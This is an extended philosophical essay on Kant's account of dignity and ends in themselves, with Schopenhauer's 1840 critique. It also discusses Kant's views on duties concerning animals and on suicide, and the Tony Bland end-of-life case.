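Dean reasons that an end in itself has value for everyone, whatever they happen to want. Since its value does not depend on anyone's desires, he argues, it is valuable in all circumstances, which makes it good without qualification. Only a good will is good without qualification, so only a good will can be an end in itself, and "humanity" must be another name for it.

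Several passages fit this reading well. The examples of dignity at 4:435 are examples of good conduct, and Kant immediately asks what justifies the claims of "the morally good disposition or virtue". He later says that even God must judge the worth of rational beings only by their selfless conduct (4:439). Dean adds a line from the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where Kant writes that only a good will can give a human being's existence absolute value (5:443). Bader, who disagrees with Dean, quotes lecture notes in which Kant reportedly says that man has dignity only insofar as he is morally good.

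The obvious obstacle to Dean's reading is the word "capable" at 4:435. Dean replies that the German *fähig*, like the English word, often describes an ability that someone has shown. A capable surgeon, for example, already has the skill rather than just the potential to learn it. He also argues that if the mere capacity for morality already had the highest worth, nobody would have a reason to develop it. This second argument is weak, because a citizen has the full right to vote whether or not she studies the issues, and she still has reason to study them. Kant says that humanity contains "predispositions to greater perfection" which it would be wrong to neglect (4:430), so he evidently thought that someone could already have humanity and still need to improve.

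Glasgow objected in 2007 that Dean conflates two kinds of value. In Glasgow's view, to call something good is to say that we want to preserve it, promote it or otherwise bring it about. Humanity instead has moral status, as something that already exists and that we have to acknowledge in what we do. It can therefore have value for everyone, whatever they want, without being good in all circumstances. On this account, a person with the necessary rational capacities is an end in itself whether their will is good or bad.

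Dean answers that Kant never clearly draws this distinction. Kant uses the same noun, *Wert*, for the worth of a good will and the worth of humanity, and calls both absolute. Dean reads Kant's mature work as explaining all value by what rational agents would choose, which rules out a separate kind of value called moral status. Dean adds that humanity is partly something to bring about, because Kant tells people to strive towards an ideal of humanity.

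Kant's use of the noun "worth" in both cases proves little, since he also uses it for the relative worth of mere things. The fact that he calls both kinds of worth absolute is harder to explain away. But Glasgow's argument does not require Kant to have had a finished theory of two kinds of value. At 4:437 Kant contrasts ends that we produce with an end that we must never act against, and this contrast is enough to block Dean's inference. Each of us has to produce a good will, which is why Bader excluded it from Kant's candidates.

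### Does a murderer keep dignity?

If dignity comes from the capacity to set ends, a man who poisons his brother for an inheritance still has dignity, since he used that capacity to plan the murder. Frierson says that we may refuse to give a murderer a gun, but may not torture him to make him give up his plan. Dean objects that this gives even the choice to kill some initial weight, which the freedom of others then outweighs. Frierson replies that we must respect the poisoner's capacity to choose, but a particular choice deserves respect only if it is consistent with respecting everyone else's capacity. Because the plan to kill his brother fails this condition, it never had any weight to be outweighed.

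The poisoner also keeps his dignity if dignity rests on the capacity for morality. Bader notes that an animal that kills a person does not infringe anyone's dignity, because the moral law does not apply to it. The poisoner is guilty of murder only because the moral law does apply to him and he could have obeyed it. Fasoro (2018), in *The 'New Kant' on the Fundamental Value of Rational Nature*, reports Barbara Herman's view that dignity has no degrees. If she is right, the poisoner has as much dignity as the most virtuous person.

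On Dean's reading, by contrast, the poisoner seems to have no dignity. Dean still thinks we should treat wrongdoers as if they had good wills, for three reasons that Frierson reviews. First, we can never be sure that someone's will is bad, so we should presume it good, as a court presumes a defendant innocent. Second, a vicious person could still become good, and we should not hinder that. Third, good people agreeing on moral rules would want to protect others, including those without good wills, because most of them care about how others fare.

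Frierson finds all three inadequate. The presumption fails when we can reliably tell that a person is evil, which Kant thought we sometimes can. Deceit and coercion might reform the poisoner as effectively as leaving him alone, and Kant denied that we have a duty to make other people virtuous (6:386). The third reason makes the poisoner's safety depend on what good people happen to care about. Frierson also objects that, on Dean's own theory, value depends on what reason requires people to choose, so if reason requires everyone to treat the poisoner as an end in himself, he is one.

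In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that he cannot deny a vicious man all respect as a human being, even though the man's deeds make him unworthy of it (6:463). Dean, whose view this passage seems to contradict, replies in *Humanity as an Idea, as an Ideal, and as an End in Itself* (2013) that if the man is "unworthy" of respect, his own worth cannot be the reason for giving it to him. Dean now says that the humanity we must respect is an idea of reason, the thought of a human being whose reason and virtue are perfect, and not a characteristic that individuals have or lack. On this account, we respect the poisoner because we think of him under that idea.

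A simpler explanation of the passage is that people earn one kind of respect by behaving well, and owe each other another kind whatever they have done. The poisoner has lost only the first kind. Dean's explanation also raises a serious problem. Kant says that the human being exists as an end in itself (4:428), but if the end in itself is only an idea, it is no longer clear that the man in the prison cell is one. Lara Denis has made a related objection. Kant holds that a person's own humanity puts her under obligation, and since everyone is under obligation, everyone must have humanity. Dean answers that the person considered as a purely rational being binds the same person considered as a part of nature, so one part of a person is not binding another.

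Bader argues against the good-will reading on other grounds. The moral law requires people to act towards one another on maxims that everyone concerned could act on, so something has to determine who is included. If only people with a good will were included, good people would have no duties to the poisoner. Bader also holds that the law applies only between those who are included, so the poisoner would have had no duties to good people either, and killing his brother would not have been wrong.

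A good will also cannot determine who is under the moral law, according to Bader, because people acquire a good or bad will by choosing to put duty or self-love first, and they must meet the condition for being under the law before they choose. The good-will reading also leads to a contradiction about duties to oneself. Someone who uses himself merely as a means acquires a bad will by doing so. No one, including himself, then has to treat him as an end any longer, so he has not wronged himself after all.

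The point about timing is weaker when the victim is someone else, since the brother may have had a good will for years before the poisoner made his choice. Dean could say that the moral law binds everyone but protects only people with a good will. Bader needs the premise that the law binds and protects the same beings to rule this out. Kant supplies that premise when he says that all rational beings stand under the law that each should treat "itself and all others" never merely as means (4:433).

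Kant's texts therefore favour the capacity for morality as the source of dignity, but that reading has problems. It is hard to reconcile with the remark about God's judgement and the lecture notes that Bader quotes. It also requires that reason can move people to act without any desire, and Kant admits at the end of the *Groundwork* that nobody can explain how. Finally, it implies that a human being who could plan but could not act from duty would have only a price. Wood and Korsgaard avoid the last two problems, which may be a good reason to prefer their view as moral philosophy, but what Kant says about price at 6:434 counts against it as a reading of Kant.

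Even if the poisoner keeps his dignity, it limits only how the state may kill him. Ataner recounts in *Kant on Capital Punishment and Suicide* that Kant insisted murderers "must die", because no life, however wretched, is comparable to death and so no other punishment could match the crime. But Kant condemned punishments that dishonour humanity itself, such as having a criminal torn apart by dogs (6:463).

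## Kant on animals and Schopenhauer's attack of 1840

Kant thought that nobody owes dogs anything, so his objection to setting them on criminals was not made for their sake. He also taught that it is wrong to torment a dog, or to shoot it when it grows too old to work, so he had to explain why treating a dog this way is wrong if we owe it nothing.

### What Kant wrote about animals

Kant's fullest discussion of animals is in the lectures on ethics that survive in student notes under the name of Georg Ludwig Collins (27:458–460). Kant was teaching from a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten, who wrote of duties to beings beneath and above us. Kant told his students that they had no direct duties to animals. Animals are not conscious of themselves, he said, and exist only as means to human ends. He held that duties concerning animals are indirect duties, owed to humanity rather than to the animals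 themselves.

Kant gives the example of a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. Its service resembles that of a human servant, who would deserve a reward, so the master should keep the dog until it dies. If he shoots it because it no longer earns its keep, he breaks no duty to the dog, because it cannot judge what he does. But he damages the kindly and humane qualities that he ought to show to people. Kant mentions William Hogarth's engravings of the stages of cruelty (1751), in which a child who torments a dog or a cat grows into a man who drives his cart over a child, and finally into a murderer. Kant says that England keeps butchers and doctors off juries because the sight of death has hardened them. The philosopher Leibniz, by contrast, put a tiny worm back on its leaf after studying it.

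In 1786 Kant published *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, which retells the Garden of Eden story as an account of how reason developed. People first try foods that instinct did not choose for them, then learn to restrain their sexual impulses, and then begin to think about the future and their own death. Finally, the man tells the sheep that nature gave it a coat for his use, not its own (8:114). From then on he regards animals as tools and no longer as fellow creatures. He also sees that he may not speak this way to another human being, who has an equal share in nature's gifts. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, points out that the German word *Pelz* can mean fleece or pelt. She prefers "pelt", since a sheep can easily spare its fleece. On either reading, Kant describes how people came to claim this privilege but does not give a reason why the sheep should accept it.

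Kant published his main argument in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:442–443). *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) calls section 17 of the book's second part the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised, which gives it more weight than notes taken by students. In that section, Kant says that cruelty to animals violates a human being's duty to himself, because it dulls his sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a natural disposition that helps him to act morally towards people. Kant evidently accepted that animals suffer and that people can share the feeling.

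Kant draws fairly demanding rules from this. People may kill animals, but only quickly and without pain, and not for sport. They may make animals work, but not beyond their strength, and only at the kind of work people have to do themselves. An old horse or dog deserves gratitude, as if it belonged to the household. In another set of lecture notes, Kant mentions with some approval that Athens punished people who let an aged workhorse starve. He never directly discusses whether people may eat meat, though he presumably thought they may.

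Kant seems to have become stricter about experiments on animals. In the Collins lectures he calls vivisection cruel but says that its praiseworthy aim can justify it, because animals are man's instruments. In 1797 he condemns agonising experiments done "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could reach the same end without them. Korsgaard notes that it is unclear whether Kant forbids only experiments that are both merely speculative and avoidable. If so, he would still permit a painful experiment done out of mere curiosity when there was no other way to get the answer.

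### Why Kant thought we owe these duties to ourselves

The *Metaphysics of Morals* contains an argument that people can have duties only to other people and to themselves. It has five steps.

1. If I have a duty to someone, that being's will places me under moral constraint (6:442).
2. Only a being whose will can make moral laws can constrain me in this way.
3. Animals have no such will.
4. Therefore I have no duties to animals.
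5. I do have duties about how I treat them, so I must owe these duties to someone else. Kant's answer is that I owe them to myself.

Kant thinks people miss this because they mistake a duty *regarding* an animal for a duty *to* it. He calls the mistake an "amphiboly".

Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, infer that if only persons are ends in themselves, anyone may use any being that is not a person merely as a means. Korsgaard shows that Kant starts from the question of who can place others under obligation, and concludes that animals are not ends in themselves because they cannot. He does not rank humans above animals in value, as one might rank a Ming vase above a wine glass from the grocery store. Discoveries about how clever or affectionate animals are would therefore not refute him, unless they showed that animals can make moral laws.

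The first step of the argument is the doubtful one, because it assumes that a moral law can protect only those who could have made it. The members of a club can make a rule that someone must feed the clubhouse cat, even though the cat could not have made the rule. Kant would answer that the members owe this duty to one another and could repeal the rule. But nobody can repeal the prohibition on torturing the cat, so a club rule is a poor model for morality.

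A Kantian could give up this assumption without giving up very much else. Bader's case against the good-will reading of dignity needs the claim that the moral law protects everyone it binds. To include animals, a Kantian has to deny only the converse, that the law binds everyone it protects. (Wood takes another route and extends respect to beings that have only parts of rational nature.)

### Bad character and dulled sympathy

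Even if the argument about who can bind us succeeds, Kant still has to explain why someone who hurts an animal fails in a duty to himself. He gives two reasons that are easy to confuse: that cruelty to animals shows a bad character, and that it makes people less sympathetic to other human beings.

Kant told his students that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) defends him, arguing that people bring the same habits and feelings to dogs as to each other. So if a man thinks a dog's loyalty is worth nothing, we wonder how much he values loyalty in his friends. On this view, a master who shoots his old dog has acted badly even if he is kind to people for the rest of his life.

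But a carpenter who throws away a worn-out hammer is not ungrateful. If the master is ungrateful to his dog, something about the dog must make gratitude appropriate, such as its devotion or its ability to suffer. The dog itself then seems to give him a reason to look after it. Kant could reply that the dog only resembles a servant, and that mistreating a likeness can reveal a bad character without wronging the likeness, as when a man stabs a photograph of his mother. But that man is angry with his mother, whereas a man who kicks his dog may not be thinking about people at all.

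*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, objects on different grounds that if Kant thinks the analogy between humans and animals is a mistake, he should tell people to stop making it rather than to exploit it. This seems unfair, because Kant thinks the likeness in suffering and behaviour is real, and that people go wrong only when they infer that they owe the animal something.

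The dissertation's other objection is more serious. The claim that cruelty dulls sympathy and so endangers people is about cause and effect, and it may be false.

### Does cruelty to animals lead to violence against people?

*Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* (Gullone, 2011) describes a well-known test that the sociologist Arnold Arluke and colleagues published in 1999. They used the records of an animal protection society in Massachusetts to identify 153 people, all but seven of them men, prosecuted between 1975 and 1986 for deliberately beating, shooting, burning or otherwise injuring an animal. They compared these people's criminal records with those of neighbours matched for sex, age and social class.

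| Type of offence | Animal abusers | Matched neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Any other offence | 70% | 22% |
| Violent crime | 37% | 7% |
| Property crime | 44% | 11% |
| Public disorder | 37% | 12% |

The abusers were about five times as likely as their neighbours to have a record of violence, and four times as likely to have one for property crime. If cruelty mattered mainly because it dulls sympathy, we would expect a much stronger link with assault than with theft. People who hurt animals seem to break many other rules too. Police figures from the Australian state of Victoria for 1994 to 2001, which Gullone also reports, suggest a closer link with violence in particular. Offences against the person made up 25 per cent of offences by alleged animal abusers, compared with 8 per cent of offences by all alleged offenders. Neither set of figures shows that the cruelty caused the violence.

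The graduation hypothesis is that people start with cruelty to animals and move on to cruelty to humans. Its main rival, the deviance generalisation hypothesis, is that cruelty to animals is one of many antisocial behaviours that tend to occur in the same people, in no particular order. *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence* (Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera) reviewed 32 studies published between 1995 and 2017 and found some support for both. Repeated cruelty to animals in childhood, for example, predicted violence in adulthood.

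The studies are not well suited to deciding between the two hypotheses. Twenty-seven of the 32 either measured everything at a single time or asked people to remember their past. Eighteen used prisoners, often the same ones. Six papers drew on one group of 180 men and four on another of 261. Even if prisoners truthfully report that they tortured cats as boys, researchers who interview only prisoners miss the men who did the same but grew up harmless.

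Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera also report two analyses that the psychologist Glenn Walters published in 2013. When he pooled 14 studies, violent offenders were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. But in a second, smaller set of studies, past cruelty was linked as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime. According to *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions*, research with larger datasets has not supported the graduation hypothesis. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has reason to stress the danger, concedes in its factsheet *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) that abusers do not always start with animals and that most research finds cruelty alongside other antisocial behaviour. Walters (2024), in *The animal cruelty-delinquency relationship*, still treats the explanation for the link as an open question.

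Cruelty to animals sometimes comes before violence against people, then, but the evidence mostly shows that the two occur together. A shared cause could explain much of this. A boy whose father beats him may go on to hurt both animals and people without either habit producing the other. In a study by Stephen Kellert and Alan Felthous that Gullone cites, 75 per cent of aggressive criminals said they had suffered repeated and excessive abuse as children, compared with 31 per cent of other criminals and 10 per cent of non-criminals. In other cases the cruelty is part of the violence, as when a man threatens the dog to frighten his wife. In another Australian study, 46 per cent of 102 women who had used domestic violence services said their partner had threatened to hurt or kill a pet, compared with 6 per cent of 102 other women.

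Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009), as cited in *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?*, studied a case close to Kant's example of the butchers. They linked slaughterhouses to higher rates of violent crime in the surrounding area and suggested that violence at work might lead to violence against women and children. Their result fits Kant's claim, but crime rates for an area do not show whether slaughterhouse workers committed the crimes.

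So the evidence supports Kant's remark that we can judge a man by how he treats animals more strongly than it supports his claim that cruelty dulls sympathy. The second claim could still be true, as it would be unethical to test it by assigning children to hurt animals. But a duty that depends on it would be fragile. If kicking his dog calmed a man down and made him gentler with his children, the causal argument would count in favour of kicking the dog. The research also leaves out most of the animals that people harm, because the usual definitions of abuse exclude ordinary farming. If farmers can cause great suffering without becoming harsher to people, the causal argument gives them no reason to stop.

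### Schopenhauer on ends in themselves and absolute worth

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer attacked Kant's view of animals, and the moral theory behind it, in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840). He had written the essay for a Royal Danish Society of Sciences prize, which the society refused to award him although he was the only entrant. He argued that two of Kant's central phrases, "end in itself" and "absolute worth", are self-contradictory.

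Schopenhauer held that an end is whatever directly moves someone's will. An end must therefore be an end for somebody, so he thought "end in itself" made no more sense than "uncle in itself", since an uncle must have a nephew or niece. He thought worth was also relative, since a thing has worth only for someone, and comparative, since to value a thing is to rank it against something else. An absolute, incomparable worth would be like "the highest number", an impressive-sounding phrase that describes nothing. He complained that human dignity had become the watchword of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists" who had no real foundation for ethics.

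Kant can answer the first charge with his distinction between ends that we produce and ends that limit what we may do (4:437). Suppose a woman sits up all night with her sick brother. She hopes to bring his fever down, and she is also acting for his sake. She isn't trying to bring her brother about, since he already exists, but her concern for him rules some things out, such as drugging him so that she can sleep. We would ordinarily call both her brother and his recovery ends of hers.

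Even on this reply, Schopenhauer is partly right. By Kant's definition of an end, even a person can be one only for beings that have wills. "In itself" must then mean that a person is an end for every being with a rational will, whatever that being happens to want, and not that he would be an end in a universe without wills. This does not make human worth intrinsic in the strictest sense, but it is enough to forbid people to treat one another as mere tools.

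The charge about worth has a similar answer. Kant's dignity is relative only in the harmless sense that everyone has to recognise it, and it does not have to be the highest value on a scale. We understand a judge who will not sell a verdict at any price. She is refusing to treat the verdict as something for sale, not asking for an enormous sum. Kant's claim that persons are above all price works in the same way. The comparison with the highest number would work only if he had given persons the highest price.

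These replies answer the charge of contradiction by showing that Kant's phrases make sense, but they do not show that persons are ends for every rational will. Schopenhauer has a further argument against that claim. He thought that an absolute "ought" makes sense only as the command of a god, and that Kant had kept the command while leaving out the god. He compared Kant to a man who flirts all evening with a masked woman at a ball and then discovers that she is his wife. Kant answers that the command comes from our own reason. To defend this answer, he has to rely on the argument about freedom in Part III of the *Groundwork*, in which he later seems to have lost confidence.

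### Schopenhauer's other objections

Schopenhauer also accused Kant of hidden egoism. Kant says that nobody can will a world in which people refuse to help each other, because anyone might one day need help (4:423). Schopenhauer replied that this appeals to self-interest, and that a man who was sure of his own strength could happily will such a world. This is a good objection to that passage, but it does not apply to the Formula of Humanity, which bases the duty to help others on their being ends, not on what we may need from them later.

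Schopenhauer also raised a separate objection to that formula. He argued that a state that executes a murderer uses him merely as a means to frighten other people, and is right to do so. Kant would deny the premise, because he thought a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, and never merely to promote some other good (6:331). The objection is a problem for anyone who combines Kant's formula with the view that punishment exists to deter, a view Kant did not hold.

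Schopenhauer's objection about motives is stronger. Kant says we can act from duty without any prior interest in the result. Schopenhauer replied that an act of will without an interest is an effect without a cause. Kant does name a motive, respect for the moral law, so he is not asking for uncaused actions. But since he admits that nobody can explain how reason alone can move us, he has little to offer a reader who doubts that it ever does.

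Schopenhauer praised Kant's formula only as a very accurate description of selfishness. He thought that when we meet someone new, we usually ask first whether that person could be of any use to us. He imagined a man running for his life who asks a pedlar for a way to escape, and the pedlar asks whether the man needs any of his wares.

### Animals and the morality of compassion

Kant's claim that animals are things angered Schopenhauer most. He called it "odious and revolting" that we should pity animals only to practice sympathy for people. If animals are only means, he wrote, people may use them for vivisection, bullfights and horse races, and may whip them to death in front of overloaded quarry carts. He blamed this attitude on the Bible, partly in crude antisemitic language that adds nothing to his argument.

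Schopenhauer is unfair to Kant's practical rules, which forbid overworking a horse, let alone whipping it to death. His criticism of Kant's reasons for those rules is stronger. Someone who feels sorry for a beaten horse feels that the beating should stop because the pain is bad for the horse. Kant wants people to cultivate this feeling, but his theory implies that the horse's pain is not in itself a reason for anyone to do anything. Korsgaard traces the problem to Kant's view of emotions. He regarded sympathy as something like a taste, which happens to make people want to do what duty requires. If sympathy can instead make us aware of real reasons, as she believes, then what we feel when we see the horse beaten is evidence against Kant.

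Schopenhauer replaced respect for reason with compassion as the basis of morality. He thought every human action comes from egoism, which seeks one's own good, from malice, which seeks another's harm, or from compassion, which seeks another's good. In his view, only compassion gives an action moral worth. It makes another's suffering move me as directly as my own, though I remain aware that the suffering is his. Its weaker form, the source of justice, stops me from hurting others, and its stronger form makes me help them. Together they give Schopenhauer's rule to harm no one and help everyone as far as one can.

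Since animals suffer, this rule covers them directly. Schopenhauer tells how the hunter William Harris shot a female elephant in Africa in the 1830s. The next morning Harris found her calf still beside the body. It came up to the hunters and put its trunk around them as if asking for help, and Harris wrote that he felt as if he had committed a murder. On Schopenhauer's theory, Harris was responding to what he had done to the elephants, whereas on Kant's theory, he wronged himself by killing her for sport.

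Schopenhauer's practical conclusions are surprisingly close to Kant's. He allowed people to eat meat because he thought the capacity for pain grows with intelligence, so that people in cold countries would suffer more without meat than animals do in a quick death. He wanted slaughterers to use chloroform to make that death easier. He also thought people could make animals work, as long as they did not overwork them.

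Compassion has weaknesses that Kant's theory was meant to avoid. Most people feel more for a dog than for a rat, and more for a child they can see than for thousands they cannot. Schopenhauer recognised that feelings come and go, and said that a just person needs firm principles for when he feels no compassion. But he also believed that people are born compassionate or hard-hearted and cannot change, so he could give a cruel man no reason to stop. Compassion also does little to protect a healthy man whose organs could save five patients, since we can pity the five as well.

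Kant's distinction between two kinds of ends answered the charge of contradiction, but it does not exclude animals. A horse, like a person, exists before anyone acts, and a driver can put down the whip for the horse's sake. To exclude the horse, Kant needs the separate premise that only a being who can make moral laws can place us under obligation. Korsgaard and the American philosopher Tom Regan both later denied that this premise justifies excluding animals.

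## Whether the worth lies in being alive or in being a person

Kant thought that human beings, who are animals as well as persons, have duties concerning their own animal life. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he calls self-preservation the first of these duties, though not the most important (6:421). If he forbade suicide because being alive is valuable in itself, his theory would protect human life as such, but if his reason was the worth of the person who is alive, it might not protect a human body that can no longer support a person.

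### Kant's arguments against suicide

The *Groundwork* contains two arguments against suicide. Both concern a man driven to despair by a series of misfortunes who can still reason about what to do. In the first, the man's maxim is to shorten his life out of self-love when living longer threatens more evil than it promises satisfaction (4:422). Kant says this could not be a law of nature, because a feeling that exists to keep us alive would then also destroy us. This argument is weak. A fever usually helps the body fight an infection but occasionally kills the patient, and nobody thinks nature contradicts itself when this happens. Uleman points out that Kant uses suicide again in the *Critique of Practical Reason* to illustrate the universal-law test.

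Kant argues from the Formula of Humanity that a man who kills himself to escape his troubles uses his own person merely as a means to keep his condition tolerable until his life ends (4:429). Since a human being is not a thing, he may not dispose of the humanity in himself by maiming, damaging or killing himself.

The despairing man does not obviously use himself *merely* as a means, because he consents to what he does to himself, unlike the lender whom the false promise deceives. In 1797 Kant quoted the legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person who consents, and admitted that it seems absurd to say a man can injure himself (6:422). Accounts of the formula that rely on actual or possible consent therefore do not give Kant the result he wanted here. He needs instead the idea that the man gives up something with dignity in exchange for relief, which has only a price.

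In his lectures on ethics, Kant says that a man may have his foot amputated if it endangers his life, because he gives up a part of his body to preserve his person. A man who kills himself gives up his person to improve his circumstances, and nobody is left to enjoy the improvement. But he would probably say that he is acting for his own sake, just as the children of a dying woman may hope for her sake that she will not linger. Kant's step from "he ends his life to escape misery" to "he uses himself merely as a means" requires the assumption that nobody can end a person's life for that person's own sake, which he does not argue for in 1785.

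In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant sets aside whatever a man owes to his wife, his children, the state and God, and asks whether he must preserve his life simply because he is a person (6:422). Kant argues that he must, because nobody can have the authority to release himself from all obligation. But a man's obligations end with his death, however he dies, so he does not break them by dying. We might still blame a debtor who killed himself to avoid paying, but Kant has set aside debts to other people. The only duty left for the man to evade is his duty to himself, and the argument was supposed to show that he has that duty.

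Kant also argues that to destroy the subject of morality in one's own person is to remove morality itself from the world, as far as one can (6:423). This fits the reading on which people have dignity because they are capable of morality. Kant more likely meant that a man who kills himself shows contempt for his moral nature by sacrificing it to his comfort than that the world ought to contain as many moral beings as possible. The second view would turn the end in itself into a goal to bring about, and would give people a duty to have children. The Stoics thought a wise man could leave life as calmly as he would leave a smoky room. Kant replies that someone with the courage to do this has discovered in himself something worth more than life, which should have given him a strong motive not to kill himself.

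Kant applies the same prohibition to parts of the body. He counts selling a tooth for transplant into someone else's mouth as partial self-murder, along with being castrated to earn an easier living as a singer. Even selling one's hair, he says, is not entirely blameless.

### The questions Kant left open

Kant follows these arguments with a list of "casuistical questions", which he does not answer (6:423–424). He asks whether it was self-murder when Curtius, a hero of Roman legend, plunged to certain death to save his country, and whether a man may kill himself to forestall an unjust death sentence, as Nero allowed Seneca to do. He asks whether Frederick the Great did wrong by carrying a fast-acting poison in war, presumably so that no enemy could capture him and force a ransom on his country. He also asks about a man bitten by a mad dog who felt the disease coming on and killed himself,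 explaining in a letter that he did not want to harm anyone in his madness. Finally, Kant asks about smallpox inoculation, which in his day meant giving the patient the disease. Unlike a sailor, who does not make the storm he sails into, the patient brings the danger on himself, though he does so to stay alive.

Scholars disagree about what these questions are for. Schuessler (2021), in *Kant, casuistry and casuistical questions*, denies that those about strict duties, such as the duty not to kill oneself, are casuistry in Kant's own sense. Ramsauer (2026), in *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, takes the questions as examples of difficulties that people really face and can begin to overcome by understanding their source. Scholars also disagree about the answers. Yvonne Unna argued in 2003 that Kant had answered four of the five questions elsewhere, or at least suggested answers, and that he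 always rejected suicide. Dennis Cooley thinks Kant would have allowed the bitten man to kill himself, and perhaps required it.

Whatever Kant's own answers were, his argument at 4:429 does not cover these cases. The bitten man gives up his last few days to keep other people safe, not to keep his own condition tolerable, and the inoculated patient is trying to preserve his life. If any of them does wrong, it must be for some other reason. The argument about removing morality from the world hardly applies to a man who is about to lose his reason anyway.

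### Living and living honourably

Kant told his students that suicide is wrong, but not because life is precious. If that were the reason, each person could decide how highly to prize their own life, and suicide would often be prudent. He said that "life is not to be highly regarded for its own sake" and that we need not live happily, but must live honourably while we live. He considered a soldier a coward for running away and leaving his comrades in danger, but did not count dying in their defence as suicide. If someone can stay alive only by behaving disgracefully, he thought, the duty to preserve life gives way to a higher duty.

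This agrees with Kant's published work. In the *Groundwork* he argues that if nature's purpose had been only to keep us alive and happy, instinct would have served it better than reason (4:395). He also defended the death penalty and, as Ataner explains, even held that a murderer has in effect killed himself by killing someone else. He could not have held these views if he had thought ending a human life was always wrong.

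In his lectures, Kant forbids the despairing man to end his life because we can use our freedom only through our bodies, so whoever destroys his body destroys his freedom too. Life matters because a person needs it to act. This means that Kant valued being alive only for the sake of the person.

Kant drew some repellent conclusions from this. He said that a woman who can save her life only by surrendering her body to another's will must let herself be killed. But a man who forces her treats her as a thing, and she does not treat herself as one by surviving. Kant also said that anyone may treat a person who kills himself as a beast, because he has thrown away his humanity. A few lines later he said that humanity deserves esteem even in a bad man, which is much closer to what he published.

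### Tony Bland

Kant did not discuss a human being who is alive but will never again act. Modern medicine has made such cases fairly common, and English judges had to decide one in *Airedale NHS Trust v. Bland* (1993). According to the House of Lords' judgment, Anthony Bland was 17 when the crowd at the Hillsborough football ground crushed his lungs on 15 April 1989, cutting off the oxygen to his brain. His cerebral cortex, the part of the brain on which consciousness depends, turned to fluid, but his brain stem survived, so in law he was alive. Fisher adds in *On Not Starving the Unconscious* that he breathed without help, yawned, and started at loud noises. Doctors fed him through a tube in his nose and once operated on him without an anaesthetic, because he could feel nothing. With this care he might have lived for many years.

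Bland had never said what he would want in such a state. His father told the court that he "certainly wouldn't want to be left like that". The hospital asked whether it could lawfully stop feeding him, and three courts in turn ruled that it could.

In the House of Lords, Lord Goff called the sanctity of human life a fundamental principle but not an absolute one, since a patient may refuse treatment that would save him. He argued that the judges should ask whether it was good for Bland that doctors keep prolonging his life, not whether it was good for him to die. Lord Keith doubted that anyone could compare continued life with death for a man who would never feel anything, and thought it must be a matter of complete indifference to Bland whether he lived or died. But he added that the treatment invaded Bland's body without his consent and did him no good.

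The judges still held that a lethal injection would have been murder. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that the purpose of stopping the feeding was to bring about Bland's death. Lord Lowry imagined a non-lawyer complaining that the law had drawn a distinction without a difference.

Lord Justice Hoffmann, in the Court of Appeal, had written that Bland "is alive but has no life at all". He asked why letting Bland die should seem tragic when nothing that happened could matter to him any longer. He answered that almost everyone feels that human life has an intrinsic value, whether or not it is valuable to the person living it or to anybody else. But people also believe in self-determination and the dignity of the individual, and he thought these principles conflicted with the sanctity of life in this case. Counsel for the Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that since Bland felt no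 pain, nothing weighed against the value of his life. Hoffmann replied that people can have interests in things they never experience, which is partly why we carry out the wishes of the dead.

### Being alive and having a life

The American philosopher James Rachels had based a theory on this distinction in *The End of Life* (1986), where he argued that having a life is profoundly different from merely being alive. A life in his sense has a biography, with plans, friendships, work and disappointments. He held that being alive matters because nobody can have these things without it. *Rachels, Chapter One*, a set of teaching notes on another of his books, reports the argument that being alive did no good to Baby Teresa, an infant born without most of her brain, because she could not act, think or relate to others.

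On this view, in April 1989 Bland lost everything that made being alive good for him, and the doctors who stopped feeding him four years later took nothing more away. Ruddick, in *Biographical Lives*, says that Rachels hoped doctors would replace the sanctity of life with a "Sanctity of Lives" and stop prolonging life once a patient had permanently lost consciousness. Ruddick himself thinks that lives can continue after that, because other people share them and can carry them on by commemorating the dead. That may be true of Bland's life, but his parents could remember him without doctors continuing to feed him through a tube.

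Rachels gives a convincing account of what staying alive is worth *to* someone, but it is less clear what he can say about people with very little biography. A woman with advanced dementia may have no plans and recognise nobody, yet still enjoy music and feel frightened at night. She has much less of a life than she once had, but it does not follow that she matters less. Hoffmann avoided this problem by limiting his remark to people with no consciousness, and he insisted that Bland differed in kind from a conscious person with severe disabilities.

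Joseph Raz argued in *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001) that being alive is a precondition of good things but is not itself unconditionally good for the person who is alive. It is not even a means to good things, since someone has to be alive to suffer as well as to enjoy anything. On this view, Bland's survival had no value for him because he could have neither good nor bad experiences. Lord Keith said much the same when he spoke of indifference. Raz still thought that people are valuable in themselves and that we owe them respect, whether or not it is good for them to go on living.

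The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to explain why so many people feel that something is lost even when a death harms nobody. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he argued that human life is sacred in the way that a great painting or an animal species is. We think it would be a terrible waste to destroy a masterpiece once it exists, even though we do not think the world needs as many paintings as possible. On his account, a human life is sacred because of the creative investment that has gone into it, partly from nature or God and partly from the parents who raise a child and the person's own choices. This explains why the death of a young woman usually seems worse than the death of a very old one. A great deal has been invested in the young woman's life, and most of what was expected to come of it will never happen.

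Dworkin's theory shows why people disagreed about Bland's case, though it does not settle it. Two people trying to respect the sacredness of his life could reach opposite conclusions. One who puts most weight on nature's investment may think stopping the feeding insults it. Another who cares more about what Bland and his family had put into his life may think the disaster had already wasted that investment, and that keeping his body going for another forty years would only make the waste worse.

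Hoffmann had read the manuscript of Dworkin's book and acknowledged his debt to it, but he refused to reconcile the principles in this way. He conceded that if the sanctity of life were defined to include dignity and fulfilment, Bland's death would not violate it. But he thought this definition would not satisfy the many people who felt that the death did violate it, and he thought it better to admit the conflict.

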